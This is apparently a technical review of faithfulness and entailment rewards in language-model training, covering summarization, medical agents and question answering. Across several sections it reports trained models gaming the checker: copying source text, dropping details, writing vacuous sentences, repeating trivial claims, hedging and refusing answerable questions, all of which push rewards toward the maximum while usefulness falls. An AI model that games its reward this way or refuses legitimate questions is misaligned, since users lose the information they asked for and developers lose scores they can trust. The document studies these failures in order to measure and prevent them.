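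The reward had less effect where the supervised model already did well. On summaries of Reddit posts, the checker's acceptance rate rose from 94.1% to 99.4%, density rose from 3.86 to 4.14, and length fell by about one token. When the Reddit-trained models summarized CNN/DM articles, acceptance rose from 92.5% to 95.0% and density fell slightly. A model that Stiennon and colleagues had trained on human preferences had a 94.6% acceptance rate on Reddit posts, and its summaries averaged 37.1 tokens, compared with 26.6 for the entailment-trained model. People did not rate any of these summaries for the comparison, so it's unclear whether the higher acceptance rates reflect better summaries.

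### Regularization, temperature and model size

Roit and colleagues ran 24 combinations of α (0.1 to 0.8) and temperature (0.1, 0.3 and 1). A smaller α led to higher checker scores, lower ROUGE and shorter summaries. The researchers think the policy learned to avoid errors by mentioning fewer details.

Raising the temperature also raised the checker's scores and lowered ROUGE, even with α fixed. They explain that a higher temperature produces more varied summaries, so the policy explores further from the wording of the references. This makes sense because the algorithm can only reinforce summaries it samples. The two versions in the table differ in both temperature and α, so α alone doesn't account for the difference in their results.

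For any given α, policies trained at a lower temperature used more words from the article but had lower checker scores, which goes against the idea that copying is the easiest way to score well. Reusing the article's words doesn't guarantee entailment, because a summary can combine them into a wrong statement.

In one case, model size mattered more than either setting. The researchers trained models with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters using the same settings, and the checker's scores rose considerably for all three. The scores alone did not reveal that the smallest model's summaries had shrunk to half the length of the references. The two larger models' summaries stayed roughly the same length as before.

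Roit and colleagues offer two possible reasons. A larger policy may be better at satisfying several demands at once. The KL penalty may also work better because the starting model is larger too, and a stronger starting model gives a lower probability to uninformative summaries. The experiment changed the size of both models together, so it can't separate these explanations. Pairing a small policy with a large starting model would be one way to test them.

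The collapse was avoidable. Because the smallest model was unstable, the researchers used a temperature of 0.3 for it in the main test results. Its summaries then averaged 17.7 tokens, down from 20.5 before reinforcement learning, while the checker's acceptance rate rose from 52.4% to 79.9%. A developer would have to measure summary length to tell this run from the collapsed one.

### Rewarding each step of reasoning

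Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, rewarded each sentence of a model's reasoning separately to target the sentences that were wrong. They used small models that reason in writing before answering a question about a given text. If the final answer is wrong, every token of the reasoning gets −1. If it is right, a checker compares each sentence with the text, and the tokens of that sentence get +1 or −1 depending on the result.

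The models learned to exploit the entailment reward by writing sentences that were correct but added nothing. The researchers responded with two penalties. One applies to sentences that closely resemble earlier ones and grows each time the model returns to the same point, and the other applies to repeated word sequences. They also added a resampling step. When the checker rejects a sentence, training cuts the reasoning there and has the model continue from the last good sentence, so the algorithm can compare two continuations of the same beginning.

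For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the average share of faithful answers across five question-answering datasets from 66.2% to 79.8%, as judged by another language model. Answer accuracy, measured by F1 score, rose from 44.9 to 62.3. Without resampling, faithfulness reached only 67.2%, so the sentence rewards and penalties alone barely improved it. Removing the penalty for uninformative sentences lowered faithfulness by about 2 points and accuracy by 1 point.

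The same experiments show a risk of rewarding only correct answers. With ordinary GRPO, the share of faithful answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 90.1% to 81.8%, while the full method reached 91.5%.

### MedAgent-R1 and the faithfulness gate

*MedAgent-R1*, from August 2026, describes a similar problem in a 7-billion-parameter medical model that searches guidelines, drug databases and research abstracts before it answers. Its training rewards both correct answers and explanations with citations. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but fabricated claims rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. A claim counts as fabricated if it has no citation or none of its cited passages supports it.

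In one example, the model correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin for a diabetes patient who had survived a heart attack. It then claimed from memory that empagliflozin had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The actual reduction was 14%, and 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. A reward for the correct recommendation would also reinforce the wrong claim.

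The researchers' remedy is a gate that withholds credit for a correct answer unless its explanation passes the checker:

$$R = r_{\text{acc}}\cdot \mathbb{1}[r_{\text{faith}}>0] + 0.2\,r_{\text{valid}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{faith}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{concise}}$$

Here r_acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, r_valid rewards searches that return relevant passages, and r_concise penalizes each search. To compute r_faith, the checker scores each claim against the passages it cites and keeps the claim's highest score. If every claim scores above 0.7, r_faith is the average of these scores. Otherwise r_faith is −0.5 and the gate closes.

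In a hypothetical example, a model answers correctly and gives an explanation with three claims that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. Ignoring the search terms in the reward, it receives 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. If better evidence raises the third claim's score to 0.8, the average is 0.87 and the reward is 1.43. If the model instead deletes the third claim, the average is 0.9 and the reward is 1.45. The gate heavily penalizes an unsupported claim, but it does not reward the model for explaining more.

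The model doesn't seem to have taken this route in the experiment. Fabricated claims fell to 4.7%, while accuracy stayed at 75.1%. The researchers also scored the explanations against lists of claims that physicians thought a good answer should contain. This score, which falls when important claims are missing, rose from 65.1 before reinforcement learning to 82.6. With the answer-only reward, it fell to 58.7.

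Removing parts of the reward shows how much each contributes:

| Version | Accuracy | Fabricated claims | Match with physicians' claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |
| Full reward without the gate | 75.0% | 12.8% | 74.2 |
| Full reward without the search penalty | 74.9% | 5.8% | 81.5 |

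The gate clearly helps, though the graded faithfulness term alone also reduces fabrication from its starting level. The search penalty makes little difference, so citing many passages in the hope that one fits seems to have been a smaller problem than the researchers feared.

They also looked for gaming directly. The trained model named 2.3 medical terms per sentence, compared with 2.1 for the answer-only version, so its claims had not become vaguer by that measure. Word overlap with the evidence rose only from 0.31 before reinforcement learning to 0.34. When the researchers replaced the retrieved passages with irrelevant ones, accuracy fell by 16.6 points, compared with 5.2 for the answer-only model. This is probably the most convincing test, because a model that only added citations to its answers would not need the passages.

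Doubling the weight on faithfulness from 0.5 to 1 raised the match with physicians' claims to 86.2 but lowered accuracy to 74.1%, and the researchers observed hedging. They checked for vague language only in the version with the lower weight.

The fabrication rates come from GPT-5.5 rather than the checker used in training. Two physicians reviewed 300 claims and found that 5.2% of the full model's claims were fabricated, compared with 29.9% of the answer-only model's. That sample deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had marked as fabricated, so it is better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size. A 14-billion-parameter version gave similar results, but the researchers did not test larger models. They built the benchmark themselves, and they acknowledge that an entailment checker can miss misleading emphasis or an omitted caveat. In medicine, omitting a caveat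 could matter as much as inventing a fact.

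## Why does copying the source raise the score?

A checker rejects a copied sentence much less often than one the model writes itself, so a model can raise its average score by copying more. Pham and colleagues trained models to answer open questions from retrieved passages. After reinforcement learning with the share of supported sentences as the reward, one of their models copied almost three quarters of its words. But copying rose only slightly when Roit and colleagues trained summarizers on an entailment reward, and the answers in *MedAgent-R1* barely moved closer to the wording of their evidence.

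### How often copied and authored sentences fail

To measure the difference before any training, the researchers sampled eight answers per question from four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. They counted a sentence as copied if its copy share was at least half, and as authored otherwise. Averaged over the models, the checker rejected authored sentences 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones, depending on the question set. For the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, the rates were:

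| Question set | Authored sentences rejected | Copied sentences rejected | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5, Reddit questions that ask for simple explanations | 23.9% | 3.0% | 20.9 |
| ASQA, factual questions that need a long answer | 15.3% | 4.2% | 11.1 |
| RAGTruth, everyday questions with three passages each | 7.7% | 3.4% | 4.3 |
| ClapNQ, questions with one passage that contains the answer | 3.6% | 1.1% | 2.5 |

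Two held-out checkers gave the same result in 31 of 32 comparisons. Human labels show an even larger gap. RAGTruth includes 131,087 sentences from other models' answers, in which annotators marked every unsupported span. They found errors in 12.2% of the authored sentences and 1.9% of the copied ones. The error rate fell steadily as copying increased, from 13.7% in the tenth of sentences with the lowest copy share to 0.6% in the tenth with the highest. The advantage of copying is therefore mostly real, and a better checker would not remove it.

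A sentence that counts as copied can still be wrong, because the definition lets up to half of its words differ from the source. "The Harrow bridge closed on Monday after engineers found a crack in two cables" has a copy share of 12/14, or 0.86, but the source mentions only one cable.

These figures don't prove that rewording causes all of the extra errors. A model may tend to copy when a passage answers the question directly, and to use its own words when it has to combine several passages or supply information they lack. That is harder, so part of the difference in errors probably comes from the content of the sentences.

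The advantage also extends beyond literal copies. Pham and colleagues took authored sentences that added information beyond the question and grouped them by how closely each resembled its nearest sentence in the passages. The reward's checker accepted 74.8% of the least similar third, 86.2% of the middle third and 91.4% of the closest third. A held-out checker showed the same trend. Close paraphrases therefore get much of the benefit of copying, wherever a developer sets the cut-off for what counts as a copy. Some of this effect may come from checkers that rely on shared words.

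### The score as a straight line

The effect on the score follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are authored. Let s_c be the share of the copied sentences that the checker supports, and s_a the same share for the authored ones. The number of supported sentences is n_c s_c + n_a s_a. Dividing by n, and writing ρ for the share of copied sentences n_c/n, gives

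$$R = \rho\, s_c + (1-\rho)\, s_a = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

If the two support rates stay fixed, the score is linear in ρ with slope s_c − s_a. The slope is positive whenever copied sentences pass more often than authored ones, as they did for every model and question set in the experiment.

The human labels give s_a = 0.878 and s_c = 0.981, so the slope is 0.103. If a model copies 30% of its sentences, its score is 0.878 + 0.3 × 0.103 = 0.909. If it copies 80%, the score is 0.960, although its own sentences are no more reliable. To reach 0.960 while copying only 30%, the model would have to cut the error rate of its own sentences from 12.2% to about 4.8%, which is much harder to learn than copying 80%.

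The incentive to copy varies a lot between tasks. With the checker's rates for Qwen3.5-9B, the slope is 0.21 on ELI5 and 0.025 on ClapNQ, so copying raises the score about eight times as much on questions that call for an explanation as on those whose answer is in a single passage. The incentive also tends to be larger for weaker models. On ASQA, the slope is 0.185 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.111 for Qwen3.5-9B. If a model's own sentences were as reliable as its copies, which is unlikely, copying would not raise the score.

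As the formula predicts, real answers that copied more scored higher on average than other answers to the same question, for every model and question set. Choosing the highest-scoring of the eight samples raised the copy share in every case, so best-of-n reranking also favors copying.

### What training did to the answers

Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on the score in several ways, using 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. Plain GRPO used eight answers per question and no KL penalty. DPO used pairs of the original model's answers, ranked by the same score. The instructions always asked for an answer "in your own words", but the reward did not depend on following them.

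| Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA | Before training | Plain GRPO | DPO | DPO, pairs matched for copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 87.1 | 98.9 | 94.6 | 90.4 |
| Copy share | 38.8% | 72.8% | 53.4% | 44.9% |
| Words per answer | 74 | 14 | 56 | 60 |
| Answers with no authored sentence | 15.4% | 81.0% | 37.2% | 24.7% |
| Exact match | 45.5 | 27.6 | 41.8 | 43.8 |

Exact match is the share of the expected short answers that appear somewhere in the model's text. Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum while exact match fell by 18 points. The model now typically wrote a single copied sentence, so it was using two shortcuts, copying and writing less. The answers shrank within the first quarter of training, and the copy share passed 70% by the midpoint.

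A held-out checker would not have caught this. It rated 96.1% of the authored sentences as supported after GRPO, up from 82.5%. But four out of five answers no longer contained an authored sentence, so the 96.1% covers only the remaining fifth of answers.

DPO also increased copying, though less than GRPO did. The researchers suspected that copying rose because the preferred answers contained more of it, so they built a second set of pairs in which the two answers' copy shares differed by at most 0.02 and their sentence counts by at most one. Training on these pairs still raised the copy share by 6 points, compared with 15 for the unmatched pairs. Matching removes the difference in literal copying, but the better-supported answer is probably still worded more like the passages. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller increase is less certain.

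With plain GRPO, the copy share of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, fell from 45.5% to 4.6%. The model settled instead on sentences such as "A film was made." and "A song was released.", which earned a reward of 99.8 with an exact match of 0.5. Both models earned almost perfect rewards without answering the question well.

The difference from the summarization results probably has several causes. Roit and colleagues always used a KL penalty. Their BBC summarizer also started out copying very little, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already produces at least occasionally. Qwen3.5-9B took 39% of its words from the passages before training, so it had plenty of copied text to reinforce. A KL penalty kept its copying at about the original level, but the model then refused more questions and wrote shorter answers.

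### Why GRPO reinforces copied and grounded sentences alike

GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so whether a sentence becomes more or less likely depends on the rest of its answer. Pham and colleagues illustrate this with two answers to one question. One has three supported sentences, one of them copied, and gets a reward of 1. The other has two supported sentences in the model's own words and one unsupported sentence, and gets a reward of 2/3. The mean is 5/6 and the standard deviation is 1/6, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The update makes the copied sentence more likely and the two supported sentences in the other answer less likely.

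The researchers counted how often this happens in the original models' samples. They call an authored sentence grounded if the passages support it and the question alone does not. GRPO pushed about a third of all sentences neither up nor down, because their answer's reward equalled the group's average. Of the rest, it pushed up 72.0% of the copied sentences, 75.5% of the grounded ones, 58.8% of the vacuous ones, and 20.7% of the authored sentences that the passages didn't support.

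Training favored copying even though grounded sentences in the model's own words rose slightly more often than copied ones, because writing in its own words sometimes produces unsupported or vacuous sentences instead. Combining the researchers' counts for all three kinds of authored sentence, GRPO pushed up about 61% of those it moved, compared with 72% for copied sentences. Copying is therefore more likely to be reinforced overall. These counts ignore the size of each push, but their direction matches what training produced.

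The small slope of the line does not protect against this. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so when eight answers score almost the same, a small difference between them can still produce a large advantage. Over 922 training steps, a small but consistent difference in favor of copying adds up.

### What readers of copied answers get

The drop in exact match shows that information went missing, but not how people would judge the answers. Some evidence on that comes from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), which audited four services that write answers to search queries and cite web pages for them. The researchers sent 1,450 queries to each service in February and March 2023, and 34 human annotators judged the answers. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. Perceived utility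 is how strongly each annotator agreed, from 1 to 5, that the answer was helpful and informative. The researchers also measured how similar each sentence was to its evidence on the cited page using BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences.

| Service | Citation precision | Perceived utility | Similarity to cited page (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7% | 4.56 | 22.3 |
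| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 4.62 | 28.6 |

Across the four services, precision correlated at −0.96 with perceived utility and at 0.80 with similarity. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains both correlations. Copied text nearly always matches its citation, but it may not answer the question.

In one of their examples, the query was an Oxford entrance exam question about whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. The search results were mostly about biological evolution, and Bing Chat copied statements from them, so its citations were accurate but its answer was beside the point. An entailment score would have the same weakness, because the checker compares each sentence only with the source and not with the question.

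The correlations are weak evidence, since each rests on only four averages. The link between similarity and precision comes entirely from Bing Chat, and the correlation among the other three services is about −0.4. The utility ratings span less than a third of a point. Annotators may also have found unsupported answers more helpful because those answers addressed the question confidently, whether or not they were right. So the audit shows that accurate citation and helpfulness don't always go together, but not how much of that is due to copying. The researchers did not study training, and the services have changed a great deal since 2023.

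### Training a model to copy on purpose

Copying may also be the right behavior. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, began with almost the same observation as Pham and colleagues. Among the six models with answers in RAGTruth, those that copied more had fewer unsupported spans. Long, Wu and colleagues concluded that developers should train models to copy more. They were mainly concerned that when a source conflicts with what a model learned in training, the model may ignore the source and answer from its training. A model that reuses the source's words has less opportunity to do so.

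They first generated six candidate answers for each of 365 questions with a source text. Three came from ordinary prompts. The other three came from prompts designed to increase copying:

- One selected relevant sentences from the source and put them in order.
- One did the same but added short linking phrases.
- One had a model draft an answer and revise it after feedback on copying, faithfulness, relevance and fluency.

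The researchers discarded candidates that did poorly on support, copying, relevance to the question or fluency. A language model then compared the remaining ones in pairs to find the best. If the correct answer was known, they added it to the end of the best copying candidate and added wrong answers to the others. This gave about five preference pairs per question, which they used to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO.

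The main test was FaithEval, which asks questions about source texts containing deliberately false statements and gives credit for the answer that the text supports. The trained models scored 92.8%, 89.3% and 92.6%, 12.2 to 24.5 points above the best competing method for each. Some of this advantage may come from familiarity, since 241 of the 365 training questions came from FaithEval, though the researchers tested only on its other 759 questions. But accuracy also improved on unaltered sources, from 90.3% to 95.7% on average across two other question sets. Accuracy here means giving the correct answer rather than passing a checker, so copying alone can't have inflated it.

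When Long and colleagues left out the three copying prompts and kept the rest of the method, the results were consistently worse. This intervention, which the comparison of copied and authored sentences lacks, supports the view that copying can make answers more reliable.

Copying alone did not produce the gain, though. Without the correct answers added to the end, performance fell sharply, often to near the level of the untrained model. The training signal thus included correctness and relevance, which the plain faithfulness score leaves out. A competing method, CoCoLex, steers a model toward the source's words as it writes, and its results show what can happen with unselective copying, which Long and colleagues call "blind copying". With step-by-step reasoning on Llama-3-8B, its median density was 50.1, compared with 10.5 for the new method and 2.7 for an ordinary prompt. But its reasoning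 contained the correct answer to only 17.9% of the FaithEval questions, compared with 37.2% for the new method.

The benefits also depended on how clear the evidence was. On medical questions where experts had readily agreed, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 86.9%. On questions the experts had to negotiate, its accuracy rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 46.4% to 44.9%. The researchers expected this, because ambiguous evidence may contain no passage that settles the question. They also warn that a model trained to copy will repeat a source's errors, which FaithEval rewards.

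### When quotation serves the reader

The two groups disagree less than they appear to. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary faithfulness reward suits applications that need verbatim quotation. They object to using it to make a model's own sentences more reliable, because the score can rise without those sentences improving.

Whether quotation is useful depends partly on what people want from the system. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) surveyed users of search engines and language models, who preferred search engines for reliable answers from original sources and language models for convenient, personalized answers. Quoting gives them some of the reliability and sourcing of a search engine but less of the convenience and personalization of a language model.

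Quoting need not make answers worse. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) used preference training to make models quote more from their training text. This increased quoting more than choosing the best of 32 answers did, and it slightly improved fluency and similarity to reference answers. The models were not given a source text, so the result may not carry over to summarization or answers based on retrieved passages.

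Quotation works best when one passage answers the question directly and its exact wording matters, as with a legal clause, a dosage or a definition. It also helps when the model's memory is likely to conflict with the source. Long and colleagues argue that copied text is its own evidence, so the reader needs no separate citation. This is true only if the answer marks the quoted words or the reader can easily find them in the source.

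Copying the source works poorly when the answer has to combine several passages, when the retrieved text is about a slightly different question, or when the reader has asked for an explanation because the original is hard to understand. If the source is wrong or out of date, the copied text will be too, and its confident wording may make the mistake harder to notice.

If someone asks when the Harrow bridge will reopen, a model could copy "The council expects the bridge to reopen in May", which is a complete answer, or the sentence about the crack in the cable, which does not help. Both responses have a copy share of 1 and a faithfulness score of 1, so training a policy on that score alone does not favor the useful one.

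## Why do short, vague and hedged answers score well?

A vague claim is easier to support than a precise one, and an answer with fewer claims has fewer that can fail. Copying a sentence from the source at least conveys some of its information, whereas vague wording and omissions remove information. Faithfulness scores don't penalize that loss.

### Weakening a claim

One claim is weaker than another if it follows from the other but not the reverse. Suppose a source S entails a claim H, and H entails a weaker claim W. H is true in every situation in which S is true, and W is true in every situation in which H is true, so S entails W. The same reasoning works for a checker that returns probabilities. The situations in which H is true are a subset of those in which W is true, so

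$$P(W \mid S) \ge P(H \mid S)$$

An ideal checker therefore never gives the weaker claim a lower score.

In the Harrow bridge source, the council expects the bridge to reopen in May. Suppose a policy extracts the month unreliably, assigning 50% probability to May, 30% to March and 20% to June. If it names May, the sentence passes half the time. "The council expects the bridge to reopen in the spring" passes 80% of the time, and "The council expects the bridge to reopen" always passes.

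The argument has two limits. First, deleting words doesn't always weaken a sentence. For example, "The bridge is closed to lorries" becomes a stronger claim without its last two words, and a good checker would reject the shorter version if only lorries were banned. Second, the step from H to W must be strict, because the working definition of entailment accepts very probable inferences, and a chain of those can end in a claim that the source doesn't make probable.

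### Leaving sentences out

Deleting a sentence makes a text logically weaker, because "X and Y" entails "X". An ideal checker that gives one verdict on the whole output will therefore never score the text lower after a deletion.

The share of supported sentences behaves a little differently, since deleting a supported sentence from an imperfect answer lowers it. But its expected value is the average of the sentences' chances of passing, which can't exceed the highest of those chances. If a model could write four sentences with chances of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.77, writing all four would give an expected score of 0.90, and writing only the safest would give 0.98. Adding a sentence raises the expected score only if its chance of passing is higher than the average of the rest, so the best strategy is to write only the sentence most likely to pass.

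Short, vague and hedged answers score well because the score measures precision, the share of an answer's statements that are supported. It does not measure recall, the share of the necessary information that the answer includes. In the GRPO example from Pham and colleagues, deleting the unsupported sentence from the lower-scoring answer raises the advantage of every remaining token. They cite Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to reason for factuality*, as further evidence that rewarding precision alone favors short, less detailed answers.

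### How summaries changed when the verdict flipped

Roit and colleagues looked at how a policy's summaries changed as its reward rose. They used the policy with the stronger KL penalty (α = 0.2) to summarize the same 200 validation articles every 4,000 training steps. They selected 60 cases in which the checker's verdict flipped between one checkpoint and the next. In most of these, the verdict flipped only once, from unsupported to supported.

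| Change to the summary | Cases (of 60) |
|---|---|
| Dropped a detail, such as a place or time | 27 |
| Changed the claim by replacing its main verb or statement | 16 |
| Replaced a detail with a broader description | 13 |
| Replaced one participant or detail with another | 8 |

Between 27 and 40 of the 60 summaries became less specific. The exact number is unclear because some summaries changed in more than one way. In one published pair, a summary about two astronauts changed from "have landed in Florida" to "have returned to Earth", and the checker accepted the new version.

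Whether such a change is good depends on the article. If the article doesn't say where the astronauts landed, removing Florida is the right correction. If it names another place, the summary leaves out a fact that was in the article. Roit and colleagues don't report how often the article contained the right detail. The human ratings suggest that many of the changes were improvements, since the policy's summaries were rated higher than the supervised model's on both support and main idea.

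The categories are also less clean than the table suggests. In one pair that illustrates a dropped detail, the first summary says two people were arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter" after the death of a three-year-old boy. The later version omits the suspicion, but it also corrects the boy's age to four, which may have changed the verdict. The analysis includes only summaries whose verdict changed, so it can't show how many others became vaguer and kept the same verdict.

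Some systems make claims vaguer on purpose. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) trains a model to rewrite claims less specifically so that they meet a chosen level of factual accuracy. On claims from machine-written biographies, raising the target made the rewrites more accurate but less specific. Instructing a model to make each claim less specific until it was true did not produce the required accuracy. The main difference from an entailment reward is that the developer chooses how much detail to give up.

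### Trivial claims and repetition

Some faithfulness scores break a text into small claims and report the share that a reference source supports. The best known is FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 to check biographies against Wikipedia. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that a model can raise such scores by stating things that are true of almost anyone or by repeating the fact it is most confident about. For example, a biography of Joe Biden that states ten times that he is human gets a perfect score.

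Both tricks also raise the share of supported sentences. Three of the four sentences in bridge answer A are supported. Repeating the sentence about Monday's closure four more times would raise the answer's score from 0.75 to 0.88 (7/8), even though the month would still be wrong.

To test the tricks, the researchers wrote a few trivial and repetitive biographies and had Mistral-7B generate many more. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, on these biographies so that both would write this way when given an ordinary request for a biography.

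Core is a filter that runs before the claims are checked. It keeps only informative claims that don't repeat one another, in three steps:

- It starts with a list of statements that are true of nearly any subject, such as "X is a person", "X breathes" and "X is famous". A model estimates how probable each claim in the text is, given these statements.
- Each claim gets a weight equal to the negative logarithm of that probability. A claim with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets 4.6. Subtracting a small constant makes the weights of the most obvious claims negative, so the filter drops them.
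- From the remaining claims, Core chooses the set with the highest total weight in which no claim entails another. It also requires that a minimum share of the chosen claims really follow from the sentences they came from.

The rule against claims that entail one another stops a text from earning credit for both a claim and its weaker versions. If an answer states that the Harrow bridge closed on Monday and also that it closed, only one of the two counts. The weights also stop a model from earning credit by listing every possibility. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a text that claims a coin lands heads and also that it lands tails. An ordinary score would be 50%, but Core keeps the combined claim, which is false, and gives 0.

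The table shows the results for biographies, scored with FActScore, and for medical questions, scored with a method that checks claims against search results.

| Text | Biographies | Biographies with Core | Medical | Medical with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% | 83.4% | 71.3% |
| Mistral-7B, trivial claims | 83.0% | 36.2% | 83.6% | 4.2% |
| Mistral-7B, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% | 87.3% | 1.8% |
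| GPT-2, trivial claims | 82.2% | 0.7% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4% | 5.4% | 39.5% | 0.1% |

Without Core, GPT-2's trivial biographies scored 28 points higher than Mistral-7B's ordinary ones. Repetition helped GPT-2 less on biographies, probably because a model has to generate at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat it.

In another test, the researchers took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and then added trivial or repetitive sentences. Fewer than ten added sentences were enough for a corrupted biography's FActScore to overtake the original's. For example, if 10 of 20 claims are correct, the score is 50%. Corrupting five of the correct claims would lower it to 25%, but adding ten trivial correct claims would bring it back to 15/30, or 50%. The Core-adjusted score of the corrupted biographies never overtook that of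 the originals.

The evidence for Core has some gaps. Jiang and colleagues collected no human judgments, so they show only that the scores move in the expected direction. Core also lowered the score of Mistral-7B's ordinary medical answers by 12 points, and it's unclear whether those answers were padded or the filter dropped useful claims. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned their models to use the tricks instead of training them on the score, so the experiment doesn't show that training on the score would lead models to the tricks. But that risk is real, since Pham and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B settled on "A film was made." when it was rewarded only for faithfulness.

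Core was built for texts that a model writes from memory. For answers to questions about a source, the question could replace the list of obvious statements, which is roughly how Pham and colleagues detect vacuous sentences. Core also does not penalize omissions, so a biography with a single informative, correct claim would still score 100%.

### Refusing to answer

The least informative answer is a refusal, such as "The passages do not contain the answer." This is useful when true, but an ideal checker would reject it when the passages do contain the answer.

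The checker that Pham and colleagues used seems to accept most refusals. In one run, which added a penalty for copying, Qwen3.5-9B declined 64.5% of the ASQA questions and still had an average reward of 92.0. If that average counts every answer equally, then even if all the other answers were perfect, the refusals must have averaged at least

$$\frac{92.0 - 35.5}{64.5} \approx 88\%$$

The more common recipe, GRPO with a KL penalty, also increased refusals in the Qwen models. Across five question sets, the refusal rate rose from 4.9% to 23.3% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 5.3% to 43.9% for the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. The two Llama models refused slightly less often than before. Without the KL penalty, Qwen3.5-9B never refused on ASQA, probably because copying a single sentence received at least as much reward as refusing.

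Not all of the new refusals were gaming. Pham and colleagues used a language model to check whether the passages answered each refused question. It judged that they did not in 85.4% of the original models' refusals and 79.0% of refusals after GRPO with the KL penalty. The trained models still mostly declined when the evidence was missing, but a larger share of their refusals was unjustified. The reward can't distinguish justified from unjustified refusals if the checker accepts both.

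### Three kinds of hedging

Hedges such as "may", "reportedly" or "is expected to" affect a faithfulness score differently depending on how they change the claim.

Some hedges weaken a supported statement. If a source states as fact that the Harrow bridge closed on Monday, it also supports "The bridge may have closed on Monday". An ideal checker would accept this version, but the hedge gives the reader a doubt that the source doesn't justify. A hedge can also make an unsupported claim harder to reject, as in "The bridge could reopen in March".

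Other hedges reflect uncertainty in the source. The council only expects the bridge to reopen in May, so "The bridge should reopen in May, according to the council's plans" is more accurate than "The bridge will reopen in May". A training signal that penalized every hedge would teach the model to overstate such claims.

An attribution phrase can change what a claim is about. "Engineers say that repairs will cost about 2 million euros" is a claim about what engineers said. The source doesn't give the origin of the estimate, so the sentence is unsupported even though the figure is right. Adding an attribution therefore doesn't produce a weaker version of the claim, because something can be true without the named person having said it. Removing one can also be an error, since it presents a report as fact. In another of the pairs that Roit and colleagues published, the earlier summary reported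 that Afghan forces had repelled a Taliban advance on the city of Kunduz, "officials say". The later one stated without attribution that the forces had been battling insurgents in the city. The verb was weaker, but the claim no longer depended on officials, and the checker accepted it.

It's not clear how entailment checkers treat hedges in practice, and the little evidence available is indirect. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested language models that judge whether answers are correct. All of them, including GPT-4o, were biased against answers that expressed a degree of confidence, and more strongly against those that expressed uncertainty. If entailment checkers had the same bias, hedging would lower the score. But they may not, because they judge whether a source supports an answer rather than whether the answer is correct.

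*Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings* (2026) compared 100 sentences from each of several models with reference passages. An entailment model classified none of GPT-4's sentences as entailed and 38% as contradictions, which leaves 62% neutral. The paper attributes the many neutral verdicts to the models' hedged style, but it didn't compare hedged and unhedged versions of the same sentences. The neutral sentences may instead have contained information missing from the passages.

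A developer can also decide in advance how a judge treats hedges. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a prompt that tells a language model to remove the hedges from two answers before deciding whether they contradict each other. A faithfulness checker with a similar rule would treat "could reopen in March" like "will reopen in March", so the hedge would not raise the score. But it would also miss the overstatement when an answer changes a source's "is expected to reopen in May" to "will reopen in May". The paper deals with this by separately measuring how decisive each claim sounds, from 0 to 1.

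No published study appears to train a model on an entailment reward and measure how much it hedges. The closest is *MedAgent-R1*, which reports that hedging appeared when the weight on faithfulness doubled but gives no rate. Pham and colleagues count an answer as a refusal only if every sentence declines to answer, so their refusal rates don't capture an isolated hedge. A simple first test would be to add "may" to sentences that contradict a source and count how many the checker then accepts.

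### Adding recall with F1@K

One response to short answers is to reward the number of supported facts as well as their share. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, proposed a measure called F1@K. If an answer contains N facts, of which S are supported, then

$$P = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

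Measured by precision alone, an answer whose only fact is supported scores 1, while an answer with 50 supported facts out of 60 scores 0.83. F1@K also includes recall, which counts as complete at K supported facts. With K = 64, the one-fact answer has a recall of 1/64 and scores 0.03, while the longer answer scores 0.81.

Wei and colleagues designed the measure for open questions, with web searches to check each fact. No complete list exists of the facts that belong in such an answer, so K has to be a guess. *VERISCORE* (2024) sets K to the median number of facts in the answers of all the models being compared. If developers trained all of those models to write less, K would fall too. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains models to be more factual in long answers, treats K as the number of supported facts a user wants.

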